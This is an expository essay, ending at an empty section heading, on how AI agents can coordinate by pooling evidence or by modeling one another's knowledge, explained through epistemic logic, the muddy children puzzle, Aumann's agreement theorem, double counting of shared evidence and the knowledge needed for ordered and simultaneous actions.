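# Pooled knowledge and nested mutual modeling as ways for AI agents to coordinate

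## What can a group of agents be said to know?

When several AI agents work on one task, each usually has only part of the relevant information, because each has read different files or run different tests. For example, suppose three agents are investigating why a web service failed. Agent A has established that the fault is in the login, payments or search module. Agent B has checked the login module and found no fault, and Agent C has done the same for payments. No agent can identify the faulty module from its own findings, but their combined findings rule out every module except search.

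The agents can coordinate by pooling their findings, with each agent posting what it found and then drawing its conclusion from the full set. Alternatively, each can keep its findings to itself and reason about the others. A may notice that C has not called for a repair to payments and infer that C found nothing wrong there. That inference fails if C kept quiet for another reason, for instance because C thinks B already knows that payments is broken. So A has to consider what C believes about what B knows. Reasoning about the others takes fewer messages than pooling but more thought, and it fails when an agent misjudges what the others know or believe.

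Comparing pooled knowledge with nested mutual modeling requires an exact account of what a group knows at each moment. Epistemic logic, the formal logic of statements such as "agent i knows that p", provides one. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright raised the idea in the early 1950s and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it in 1962, as Fagin, Halpern and colleagues recount in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). Computer scientists began using it in the 1980s to describe networks in which no machine has information about the whole network.

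### Possible worlds

An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which of several states of affairs is actual. Logicians call the candidates possible worlds. The outage has four: the fault is in login, in payments, in search, or elsewhere. A can tell only whether the fault is elsewhere, so the other three worlds are indistinguishable to A. B can tell only whether login is at fault, and C only whether payments is. Since the fault is in search, A's candidates are login, payments and search, B's are payments, search and elsewhere, and C's are login, search and elsewhere.

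An agent knows a statement φ if φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible. In *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the same textbook, the rule reads:

(M, s) ⊨ K_i φ if and only if (M, t) ⊨ φ for every world t that agent i cannot distinguish from s.

Here M is the whole model, s is the world under consideration, ⊨ means "makes true", and K_i φ means "agent i knows φ". B knows that login is sound because login is sound in all three of B's candidate worlds. The rule also applies to statements about what agents know. In each of A's candidate worlds, B knows whether login is at fault. So A knows that B knows whether login is at fault, and therefore knows to ask B, though A does not know the answer.

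Every world is indistinguishable from itself, so the actual world is always among an agent's candidates, and whatever the agent knows is therefore true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives this principle as K_a φ → φ. Philosophers treat it as the main difference between knowledge and belief, since an agent may believe something false. Suppose B read an out-of-date log, and the fault is in login after all. B now wrongly excludes the actual world. When the three agents combine their findings, they still all agree on search, and no contradiction or error message reveals the mistake. Agents built on language models can assert things that are false, so most of what they hold is belief in this strict sense, and theorems about knowledge apply to them only as far as their information is correct.

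### From distributed to common knowledge

"The group knows φ" can mean several things. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) orders these meanings by strength. In the last column of the table, a "step" leads from one world to any world that some member of the group cannot distinguish from it.

| Symbol | Reading | Definition | Where φ must be true |
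|---|---|---|---|
| D φ | φ is distributed knowledge | Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ | In every world that no member can rule out |
| S φ | Someone knows φ | K_1 φ or K_2 φ or … or K_n φ | In every candidate world of at least one member |
| E φ | Everyone knows φ | K_1 φ and K_2 φ and … and K_n φ | In every world one step away |
| E^k φ | Everyone knows that everyone knows … φ, k times | E^1 φ = E φ; E^(k+1) φ = E(E^k φ) | In every world k steps away |
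| C φ | φ is common knowledge | E φ and E^2 φ and E^3 φ, without end | In every world that any number of steps can reach |

In the outage, search is the only world on all three agents' lists. The group therefore has distributed knowledge that search is at fault, but S fails because no single agent knows it. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows. Distributed knowledge is what a wise man would know if he had access to every member's knowledge.

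Each state implies the next weaker one:

C φ → … → E^(k+1) φ → E^k φ → … → E φ → S φ → D φ → φ

Common knowledge includes every E^k by definition. Only true things can be known, so if everyone knows E^k φ, then E^k φ is true. This means E^(k+1) φ implies E^k φ. If everyone knows φ, then someone does. If someone knows φ, a person who combined all the members' knowledge would know it too, since combining information only rules out candidate worlds. The actual world is still among the remaining candidates, so φ is true. Replacing knowledge with belief removes the guarantee that φ is true, because the members can all believe φ, and believe that they all believe it, to any depth, and still be wrong.

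Different tasks require different levels of group knowledge. A deadlock occurs when processes in a computer system all wait for one another. The system has distributed knowledge of the deadlock as soon as it occurs, but nothing can be done until a detection program makes it known to at least one process. Drivers need more, because a driver who knows that red means "stop" is still unsafe at a junction if she cannot count on the others knowing it. Some joint actions, such as an attack that two generals must launch at the same moment, require common knowledge.

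### The muddy children

The intermediate levels E^k are harder to take seriously, since few people can say what "everyone knows that everyone knows" adds to "everyone knows". The muddy children puzzle gives each level a visible effect. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except its own. Their father announces to all of them together that at least one is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can tell if their own forehead is muddy. They answer simultaneously. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and all of this is common knowledge. The muddy children answer "No" to the first k−1 questions and "Yes" to the kth.

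If only one child is muddy, that child sees no mud on the others and says "Yes" to the first question. If Alice and Bob are the only muddy children, both say "No" to the first question, because each sees mud on the other. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was muddy and said "Yes". He did not, so she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say "Yes" to the second question.

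When three children, Alice, Bob and Charlie, are muddy, Alice starts by supposing that she is clean. Bob and Charlie would then be the only muddy ones and, by the argument just given, would both say "Yes" to the second question. When they say "No", Alice concludes that she is muddy. Bob and Charlie reason the same way, so all three answer "Yes" to the third question.

Call the father's statement m. If two or more children are muddy, every child can see that m is true before the father speaks. Yet without the announcement, no child ever finds out whether its own forehead is muddy. Each child always considers it possible that its own forehead is clean, so all of them answer "No" to the first question. They would answer this way whichever children were muddy, so they learn nothing from the answers and know no more at the second question than they did at the first.

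The announcement changes what the agents know about one another's knowledge of m. Before it, with two muddy foreheads, everyone knows m, so E m holds. But Alice thinks she may be clean, and if she were, Bob would see no mud and would not know m. Alice therefore does not know that Bob knows m, and E^2 m fails. With three muddy foreheads, E^2 m holds, since Alice knows that Bob can see Charlie's muddy forehead, and likewise for the rest, but E^3 m fails. To see why, we can write a world as a triple for Alice, Bob and Charlie, with 1 for a muddy forehead. The actual world is (1, 1, 1). Alice cannot rule out (0, 1, 1). In that world Bob could not rule out (0, 0, 1), and in that one Charlie could not rule out (0, 0, 0), where m is false. No shorter chain reaches (0, 0, 0), which is why E^2 m still holds.

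The same count works for any number k of muddy children. Before the father speaks, E^(k−1) m holds and E^k m does not. Halpern and Moses note that E^k m is enough for the muddy children to work out their condition and that E^(k−1) m is not. The father's announcement adds E^k m and every higher level, because it eliminates the world without mud for everyone at once. If there are three children and all are muddy, they begin with eight possible worlds. The announcement removes one, the first round of "No" removes the three with one muddy child, and the second round removes the three with two, which leaves only the actual world.

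The children's reasoning depends on the announcement being public. If the father told each child m in private, nothing would change. Fagin and colleagues describe a variant in which the children distrust one another and each has secretly planted a microphone on all the others. Each child then knows that every other child was told m, but this only establishes E^2 m, which already held with three muddy children. The reasoning is just as sensitive to doubts about the other reasoners. If Alice thinks that Bob might think that Charlie missed the announcement, she cannot say "Yes" to the third question, even if Charlie heard it.

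The puzzle also shows how the two routes compare. From the start, the children have distributed knowledge of exactly who is muddy, because any two of them together can see every forehead. If Alice and Bob told each other what they saw, both would know the whole situation after one exchange, however many children were muddy. If the children instead draw inferences from one another's answers, they need k rounds, and the inferences fail if one child is careless.

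### One memory or several

Halpern and Moses describe a case in which D, S, E, every E^k and C are all the same: processors share a common memory, and their knowledge rests on its contents. All the processors then have the same view of the world, so if one cannot tell two situations apart, neither can the others. Combining their information removes no candidate worlds, since they all start with the same ones. Taking further steps adds none, because every step leads back into the same set. If A, B and C had worked from a single memory holding their three findings, the fault in the search module would have been common knowledge among them, and no agent would have needed to ask what another believed.

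The collapse makes the levels of knowledge equivalent, however much or little the group knows. It also happens when the processors' views never change. Those processors have common knowledge of the facts that hold in every possible state of the system, and they know nothing else.

Once each processor has its own memory and learns about the others through messages, the hierarchy is strict. Halpern and Moses explain why with two machines, R2 and D2. A message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and both machines know this. R2 sends a message that does not say when it was sent. D2 knows on receipt that R2 sent it, but R2 cannot be sure that D2 knows until ε seconds after sending. D2 cannot tell how long the message took, so it must wait ε seconds after receipt before it can be sure that R2 knows that D2 knows. Receipt may have come ε seconds after sending, so R2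 must wait until 2ε seconds after sending before it knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows. Every further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the machines never reach it.

The obstacle to common knowledge is uncertainty about when the other side learned something, not the delay itself. If the delay were always exactly ε, and both machines knew that as common knowledge, the sending of the message would become common knowledge ε seconds later. A shared clock and a time stamp in the message would have the same effect.

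A file that several language-model agents can open is close to a common memory, but not quite one. Each agent acts on a private copy of the text in its own context, and it may have read the file before another agent's latest entry. Because the age of each copy is uncertain, the agents are in the same situation as R2 and D2.

### Having nested knowledge and working it out

The second route needs theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines higher-order theory of mind in terms of what one agent believes that another knows or believes. The number of layers is called the order, or the "depth of mentalising" in *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026).

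Researchers differ in how they count the layers. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, give the example of David, who thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table. They call this second order because they don't count David's own thought. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, do count it, so the same thought is third order for them, and their sixth-order questions would be fifth order for Arslan and colleagues. Counting the layers in the statement itself, regardless of who is considering it, removes the ambiguity. "A thinks B thinks p" is then second order.

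Order in this sense describes a sentence and leaves open whether any agent has to reason through the layers. Nested knowledge is a state of information. A sentence such as "C knows that B knows that A knows p" is true or false depending on which worlds the agents can tell apart. Nested modeling is the computation an agent does to find out what another agent believes about a third. Halpern and Moses say explicitly that, under their definition, a processor can know something without being aware of it or having computed anything. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

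Agents can have many levels of knowledge without reasoning through each one. After the father's announcement, the children have infinitely many levels of knowledge about m, but they do not derive them one at a time. Everyone in their situation knows that m is true and that they are all in that situation, and every level follows from this. You and colleagues describe a question with the same structure, about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move, and knew that the others saw it, the answer is wherever the cake went. A respondent can answer this four-layer question correctly without modeling anyone. Working through every layer does not guarantee knowledge either, because an agent can do so conscientiously and still end up with a false belief if it misjudged what one of the others had seen.

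Agents may also be unable to use the information they have. The standard definition of knowledge assumes that agents draw every consequence of what they know, which logicians call logical omniscience. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) drops part of that assumption by giving each agent a depth. An agent knows a statement only if the statement is true in all the agent's candidate worlds and has no more nested layers of knowledge than the agent's depth. Taking in an announcement also uses up depth. A child's "No" in effect announces that this child does not know it is muddy, a statement with one layer, so an agent that takes it in loses one unit of depth.

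They proved that with k muddy children, a child that works out its own condition must have a depth of at least k−1 and must know that it does. Their guarantee of success also requires the child to know that a second muddy child has a depth of at least k−2, that the second knows that a third has at least k−3, and so on. With three muddy children, a child of depth one still says "No" to the third question, even though it sees two muddy foreheads and hears the same answers, as the other two do.

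## What happens when agents pool their evidence?

In the outage, the three agents had distributed knowledge that the search module was at fault, although none of them knew it individually. Distributed knowledge is information that a group's members already hold between them, whether or not they exchange it. Logicians represent the exchange separately, as a change in which worlds each agent can tell apart.

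Write s ~_i t when agent i cannot tell world s from world t. For a group G, write s ~_G t when no member of G can tell them apart. The relation ~_G is the intersection of the members' relations, and it turns the earlier definition of distributed knowledge into a formula:

(M, s) ⊨ D_G φ if and only if (M, t) ⊨ φ for every world t such that s ~_G t.

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, added an operator for the exchange itself, which they call resolution. R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information with one another. To evaluate it, we build a new model M|G, in which every member of G has the relation ~_G and everyone else's relation stays as it was. We then check φ in the same world:

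(M, s) ⊨ R_G φ if and only if (M|G, s) ⊨ φ.

### Anne, Bill and Cath

*Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) illustrates both operators with an example. Let p be "the database is down" and q be "payments are failing". Anne knows p, and Bill knows that p implies q. There are four possible worlds, and the first is the actual one.

| Database | Payments | Can Anne rule it out? | Can Bill rule it out? |
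|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Failing | No | No |
| Down | Working | No | Yes |
| Up | Failing | Yes | No |
| Up | Working | Yes | No |

Neither agent knows that payments are failing, because each still thinks a world where payments work is possible. Only the actual world is consistent with both agents' findings, so they have distributed knowledge of q. After resolution, it is the only world that either agent considers possible. Both now know q, and they have common knowledge of it, because they are like two processors that share one memory. If their axioms had been inconsistent, resolution would have eliminated every world.

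Suppose Cath is watching, and knows that Anne has checked p and that Bill has checked whether p implies q, but not what either found. In Ågotnes and Wáng's logic, outsiders know that a group is sharing its information but not what the members learn, as when colleagues watch a group go into a closed room. After Anne and Bill share their findings, Cath still considers all four worlds possible, but she knows that Anne and Bill each have both findings, and they know that she knows this.

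A series of small meetings can leave some agents with less information than one large meeting would. If Anne meets Bill and Bill then meets Cath, Bill and Cath have all three agents' information, but Anne still lacks Cath's.

### Distributed knowledge that no one can share

A group can have distributed knowledge of something that its members could not all come to know by talking to one another, so distributed knowledge should not be defined as what they could learn that way. Ågotnes and Wáng show this with the sentence "p is true, and Anne does not know p". Suppose that Bill knows p and Anne has no idea whether p is true. The only worlds that neither can rule out are ones in which p is true and Anne does not know it, so the sentence is distributed knowledge. But when Bill tells Anne that p is true, the second half of the sentence becomes false. Anne can never know the sentence, because she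 would have to know p and not know p at the same time.

Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, describe distributed knowledge as backward-looking. The members of a group can combine what they know to discover what was true before they combined it. For example, Anne and Bill can both learn that p was true and that Anne did not know it, although she knows it now. Similarly, if a shared log contains test results and the entry "Agent A has not seen the test results", the entry goes out of date as soon as A reads the log.

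Ågotnes and Wáng give an exact condition for a statement to become common knowledge through sharing:

R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ

The group has common knowledge of φ after sharing if and only if it had distributed knowledge, before sharing, that φ would be true afterwards. This is because resolution gives all the members the same relation, ~_G. As with a shared memory, φ is then common knowledge if it is true after sharing in every world that no member could rule out at the start, which is also what the earlier distributed knowledge requires.

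Sharing information does not change whether the database is down. For plain facts like this, the condition reduces to D_G φ, so any that is distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge. Only statements about what agents know can be distributed knowledge and still fail the condition.

### What the members can tell one another

The intersection definition assumes that if one member can tell two worlds apart, the others can learn to do so too, but it doesn't specify how. Some logicians prefer a stricter definition, under which φ is distributed knowledge only if it follows from statements that individual members know. Galimullin and Kuijer call this the full communication approach.

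The two definitions can give different results when the language is too weak to describe what the agents have observed. Suppose that Anne has ruled out world t but not world u, that Bill has ruled out u but not t, and that exactly the same statements of epistemic logic are true in both worlds. Everything Anne knows is true in u, because she considers u possible. Everything Bill knows is true in t, and therefore in u. Anne and Bill could tell each other everything they know and still be unable to rule out u. On the intersection definition, they can rule out both worlds. Galimullin and Kuijer suggest that they might do so by pointing at the worlds, or by merging their databases or neural networks.

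Anything a group can establish by full communication is also distributed knowledge under the intersection definition, but some distributed knowledge can't be established that way. Agents that exchange written summaries are closer to full communication, and a summary may leave out a detail that another agent needed. Passing on the original file or test output brings them closer to the case that the intersection definition describes.

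The intersection definition also assumes that agents draw every conclusion from their own information, including conclusions from their own ignorance. Crescenzi (2026), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, gives an example with two possible states. Carol can never tell which one is actual. Bob recognizes the first state whenever it occurs. When the second occurs, he should infer it from not recognizing the first, but he fails to and considers both possible. Neither agent has then ruled anything out, so the intersection still contains both states. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she can make the inference he missed and tell him.

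Crescenzi proves that in some groups no single member can make all the inferences the others make. Two members of such a group must share their initial knowledge, reason from it, and then share their conclusions. Language-model agents can also overlook what follows from their own findings, so a single round of posting evidence may not produce every conclusion the evidence supports.

### When nobody sees who has shared with whom

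Cath knew that Anne and Bill had met, but she might not know this in a system where agents can message one another privately. Balbiani and colleagues developed their logic for this case, which they call asynchronous. Agents notice only the exchanges they take part in, so what an agent knows depends on the history of exchanges as well as on the facts. If Anne and Bill share their findings, Cath cannot tell that they have, so she still considers it possible that Anne has not heard what Bill found.

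Anne and Bill become less certain too. If Anne later shares everything with Cath, Cath has both findings, but Bill does not know she has them.

This uncertainty can persist even after everyone has all the information. Add a fourth agent, Dan, and suppose that at first only Anne knows p. Three meetings take place:

1. Anne, Bill and Cath
2. Bill, Cath and Dan
3. Anne, Bill and Dan

All four agents now know everything any of them knew at the start. Anne knows that Dan knows p, because she met him at the third meeting. Cath was not there, and for all she knows, Anne has met nobody since the first meeting, when Dan had not yet learned p. So Cath does not know that Anne knows that Dan knows p. She would learn this if Anne, Bill and Cath met again, but Dan would not know that they had met.

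Balbiani and colleagues prove that, when there are three or more agents, no matter how many partial meetings have taken place, there are situations in which one more would change what some agent knows about the others' knowledge. A meeting of all the agents prevents this, because it gives them common knowledge that everyone has all the information. In the synchronous logic, they have this common knowledge as soon as everyone has all the information, even if they obtained it through partial meetings.

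Agents that pool evidence privately can therefore learn the facts without learning who else knows them. The facts are enough for an agent that only needs to know whether payments are failing, but one that must decide whether to alert Dan still has to reason about what Dan has heard.

### Exchanging conclusions instead of evidence

Agents cannot always share their evidence. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, note that it may be too large to send, illegal to share, or impossible for the recipient to interpret. A doctor's impression of a patient's mood, for example, is hard to encode for a predictive model. The agents can instead exchange conclusions, such as the probability that each assigns to a diagnosis.

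Aumann (1976) proved the classic result on such exchanges, the agreement theorem, in *Agreeing to Disagree*. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal.

To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Anne's posterior is x and Bill's is y. Take the set of all worlds they can reach from the actual one in any number of steps. Anne's information divides this set into cells of worlds she cannot tell apart, and her posterior is x in every cell. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average over the cells, so it is also x. The same argument with Bill's cells gives y. Anne and Bill started from the same prior, so x = y.

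The theorem requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior. In one of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 4, and the event occurs in worlds 1 and 4. Anne can tell only whether the world is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bill can tell only whether it is world 4. If the actual world is 1, Anne's posterior is 1/2 and Bill's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bill thinks the world may be 3. In world 3, Anne would think it might be 4, and in world 4 Bill would be certain that the event had occurred. Bill's posterior is therefore not common knowledge.

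They can resolve the disagreement by saying their numbers aloud. Bill says "1/3", which rules out world 4 for both of them. Anne then says "1/2". In world 3 she would have said "0", because Bill's announcement would have left her with only that world, so her answer rules out world 3. Bill is left with worlds 1 and 2 and changes his posterior to 1/2. He learned something from Anne's statement even though her number had not changed, just as the children learn from a repeated "No" in the muddy children puzzle.

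*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that such a dialogue ends in agreement, although the two people may first repeat the same conflicting probabilities for many rounds. It also showed that the posterior they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly.

These results assume a lot about the agents. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state, including that the agents have common knowledge of their shared prior and that they have common knowledge that each updates it by the standard rule of conditional probability. Later work has relaxed some of the requirements. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that posteriors must be close together when they are nearly common knowledge,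 and Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior. Even when the assumptions hold, the agents may agree on a poor estimate.

### Two bits and an XOR

Suppose Anne and Bill each hold the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. They have to estimate the probability that the XOR of the two bits is 1, which means that the bits differ. Whichever bit Anne holds, Bill's is equally likely to match it or differ from it, so her estimate is 1/2. Bill's is also 1/2, for the same reason. They agree before either has spoken, and their posteriors are common knowledge. If they showed each other their bits, they would both know the XOR.

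*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses this example to show that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Neither agent has made a mistake, since 1/2 is the best estimate either can give from one bit. Nested modeling does not help. However deeply Anne reasons about what Bill believes, she cannot learn which bit he has, because his estimate would be 1/2 in both cases.

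Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their procedure leads in one step to the posterior that direct sharing would have produced. In the XOR example, suppose instead that Bill's bit is 1 with probability 0.51. Anne's estimate is then 0.51 if she holds a 0 and 0.49 if she holds a 1, so it reveals her bit. Bill can then work out the XOR and tell her.

This solution requires the agents to report exact probabilities. If both agents round to the nearest ten percent, they both report 50 percent and learn nothing from each other. Agents that use phrases like "about even" or "probably not" round even more coarsely, so the problem is more common in practice than the theorem suggests.

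### When conclusions are enough

In the XOR example, the two bits together determine the answer, though either bit alone is worthless. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the agents' signals are substitutes, meaning that each signal is worth less to someone who already has the other. They measure a signal's worth by how much it reduces expected squared error. The XOR bits don't meet this condition, because learning Anne's bit reduces the error by 1/4 for someone who already knows Bill's bit but not at all for someone who doesn't. The condition must also hold after any partial exchange has narrowed down what the signals could be. When it does, two agents whose estimates are close together are also close to the estimate they would make from their pooled evidence.

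Collina and colleagues dropped the assumption that agents are perfect Bayesians with a shared prior. In their protocol, two parties see different features of the same case and take turns stating and revising a prediction. They then learn the true outcome and move on to the next case. The final predictions match the best model in a chosen class that uses both parties' features, if a "weak learning" condition holds. The condition is that whenever a model using all the features can beat a constant guess, some model using only one party's features can also beat a constant guess, if only slightly. The XOR violates this condition because no prediction from a single bit is better than always answering 1/2.

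They also prove that, for any prior, once Bayesian agents agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear function of all their features. This is consistent with the XOR example, where the best linear function of the two bits is the constant 1/2. The guarantee covers evidence whose effects can be added together, but not evidence whose meaning depends on what another agent holds.

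Even when agents' evidence can be combined, some of it can get lost if each agent speaks only once. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each agent sees one feature and the predictions of a few earlier agents. Each agent makes the best linear prediction it can from these and passes on only that prediction, so a feature that does not help on its own may be lost. For example, suppose one agent has a thermometer reading that contains an error, and another knows the size of the error but has no reading. If the thermometer agent goes first, the other can correct the thermometer agent's prediction and recover the temperature. If the agent that knows the error goes first, it can only predict the average temperature, so the thermometer agent never learns the size of the error.

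Bateni and colleagues prove that when there are three or more features and each agent has one parent, no chain of fixed length recovers the pooled answer for every dataset, even if the designer sees the data before arranging the agents. In the worst case, the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the length of the chain. If each agent has two parents, a finite network can recover the answer exactly, and the designer can fix its layout before seeing the data. But in the worst case, the network needs a number of agents proportional to the square of the number of features. A single agent that received all the features directly could compute the same prediction.

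### Counting one source twice

Combining conclusions can also make agents too confident. Suppose the search module has a 50 percent chance of being at fault, and then a log points to it. The log is four times as likely to point to search if search is at fault as if it is not, so an agent that reads the log should raise the probability to 80 percent. Two agents read the same log, and each reports "80 percent" to a third. If the third agent treats the reports as independent, it multiplies their odds of 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent. With five such reports, it reaches 99.9 percent. The correct figure is still 80 percent, because all the reports come from one log.

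Frongillo and colleagues mention the opposite extreme from the XOR, in which two experts hold identical signals and either one is useless to someone who has learned the other. The third agent cannot tell from the reports alone which case it is in, because "80 percent" does not show where it came from.

Agents that intersect their sets of possible worlds never double count evidence, since ruling out a world twice has the same effect as ruling it out once. In Ågotnes and Wáng's logic, a group that shares everything twice in a row learns nothing the second time. But when agents combine probabilities, they can double count unless they know which reports rest on the same evidence, for instance because each report names the file or test behind it. Without that information, double counting produces no error, disagreement or other sign that the result is wrong. The reports agree, and each new one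 makes the group more confident.

### What agents may pool

Agents may also have information they are not allowed to combine. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong, 2024) describes a company that sells access to two servers. One links people to user IDs, and the other links user IDs to the websites those users visit. The company may sell a customer access to either server, but European data protection law forbids selling the same customer access to both, because together they reveal which websites each person visits.

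In logical terms, the first server knows that p implies q, the second knows that q implies r, and the customer must not learn that p implies r. This is the same kind of inference Anne and Bill made about the database, except that here the harm comes from combining the facts to reach the conclusion. Whether language-model agents disclose private facts when they should is a separate, empirical question.

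A rule that labels each message as safe or unsafe cannot prevent this breach, because each message is safe for a customer who doesn't have the other. Dong's framework distinguishes permission to know something from permission to share it. It also treats sharing as directional, so a message changes only what the recipient knows. Before the second server answers a query, the system has to establish whether the customer already has the first server's data. Pooling evidence within the rules therefore requires some knowledge of what the other agents know.

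## Which joint actions require knowing what others know?

After agents pool their evidence, they may all know that payments are failing and still not know who else knows it. Whether this matters depends on what they have to do next. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives a rule for working this out from the task, called the knowledge of preconditions principle:

If φ must be true for agent i to perform an action, then agent i must also know φ (K_i φ) to perform it.

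Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to turn her away. The bank's rule is only about Alice's balance, yet the machine cannot be sure that paying her follows the rule unless it knows she has enough.

To prove the principle, suppose that the machine pays Alice without knowing that she has enough money. Then there is a possible situation in which she has too little but the machine has the same information. Since the machine acts only on its information, it would pay her in that situation too, and break the rule. The same argument works for any agent and any condition, as long as the agent's information determines whether it acts. Moses notes that variants of the principle cover agents whose information only partly determines their choice, as is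 often the case with language models.

The principle applies to conditions that must hold every time. If the bank accepted an occasional overdraft, the machine could pay customers who probably had enough money.

### Printing the largest number

Moses illustrates the principle with four agents in a line, each starting with a number. Agent 1 must print the largest of the four numbers and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and Agent 2 sends it the message "my number is 100".

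Suppose that 100 is the largest number. Agent 1 does not yet know this, because Agent 3 might have 150. If Agent 1 prints 100 anyway, it is correct only by luck, and nobody who sees only the output can tell that it was luck.

How much Agent 1 needs to hear depends on the protocol, meaning the rules the agents follow for sending messages and acting. Suppose Agent 4 sends its number down the line, and each agent after it passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received. A single message of "100" from Agent 2 is then enough for Agent 1 to know the answer. But even all four numbers are not enough if Agent 1 thinks there may be a fifth agent.

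Agent 1 can also learn from not receiving messages. Suppose that all the agents start at time 0, that a message takes one unit of time to cross each link, and that agents forward only numbers larger than any they have already sent. Agent 1 receives 100 at time 1 and receives nothing more. Since it knows that the farthest agent is three links away, at time 3 it knows that no larger number is coming.

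A designer therefore has to make sure that an agent gets the information it needs and can detect when it has enough. Agent 1 receives its last message at time 1 but should print only at time 3.

### Actions in a fixed order

The principle leads to nested knowledge when one agent's action is a condition for another's. In an example adapted from *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013), Charlie deposits money, then Anne signs a contract, and then Bill delivers the goods. Anne may sign only if Charlie has deposited the money, so she must know that he has when she signs. Bill may deliver only if Anne has signed, so he must know that she has. Since Anne can only have signed if she knew about the deposit, Bill must also know that she knows about it.

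Each further agent in the sequence adds a layer. If agents 1 to k must act in that order, and φ is a precondition of the first action, then agent k can act only when

K_k K_(k−1) … K_1 φ

is true. Moses proves this for any φ that stays true once it is true, provided that each agent remembers having acted. The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. If Anne waits a day after hearing about the deposit, Bill cannot deliver as soon as he knows that she has heard.

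The agents may not need to exchange messages. If Charlie has agreed to make the deposit at 3 pm, Anne to sign at 4 pm and Bill to deliver at 5 pm, each can watch the clock. But if Charlie may make the deposit at any time, they need to communicate.

The messages agents must send depend on what they know about time. In an asynchronous system, messages can take arbitrarily long and agents have no shared clock. According to Ben-Zvi's *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011), Chandy and Misra proved in 1986 that nested knowledge can arise in such a system only through a chain of messages that passes through the agents in order. In the example, word of the deposit must go from Charlie to Anne and then from Anne to Bill, though other agents may relay it.

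Bill does not need to hear from Anne if they share a clock and delivery times have known limits. Suppose Charlie makes the deposit at 3 pm and immediately sends both of them a message stating the time. Messages to Anne take at most four hours. Bill gets his at 4 pm, and at 7 pm he knows that Anne has received hers. If he also knows that Anne signs as soon as she hears, he can then deliver the goods.

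Ben-Zvi and Moses call this pattern a centipede. Its body is a chain of messages from the original event to the last agent, and its legs are messages certain to reach the earlier agents by the time the last agent acts. In the example, the body runs from Charlie to Bill, and one leg runs from Charlie to Anne. In a longer sequence, the legs must branch off the body in the same order as the agents act, so that the agent at the start of the second leg already knows about the event and knows that the first agent is guaranteed to hear of it. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that, in systems with clocks and delivery limits, nested knowledge of an unpredictable event always requires a centipede. A chain that passes through every agent in turn is a special case of this pattern.

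Deadlines can reverse who needs to know about whom. Suppose Bill may deliver before Anne signs, but must deliver no more than five days after she does. Bill cannot guarantee that he will meet this deadline, because news of her signature might take a week to reach him. Anne can guarantee it by delaying her signature, but when she signs, she must know that Bill will know about the deposit within five days.

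### Actions at the same moment

If Anne and Bill must act simultaneously, neither can act unless the other does, so any precondition φ of Anne's action is also a precondition of Bill's. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, Anne must know φ when she acts. Her knowing φ is then a precondition of Bill's action too, so Bill must know that she knows it. This in turn becomes a precondition of Anne's action, and so on without end. Moses concludes that agents can act simultaneously only if they have common knowledge of every precondition.

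In the firing squad problem, all the agents must act simultaneously after any one of them receives a "go" signal. They might, for example, need to change several copies of a database at the same time. The earliest they can safely act is when they attain common knowledge that someone has received the signal.

Common knowledge can arise from finitely many messages, even though it has infinitely many layers. Ben-Zvi and Moses show that, with a shared clock and known limits on message delivery times, it requires a pattern they call a broom. In a broom, news of the signal reaches some agent, and messages from that agent are certain to reach the whole group by a particular time. The agents can all act at that time.

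### The coordinated attack problem

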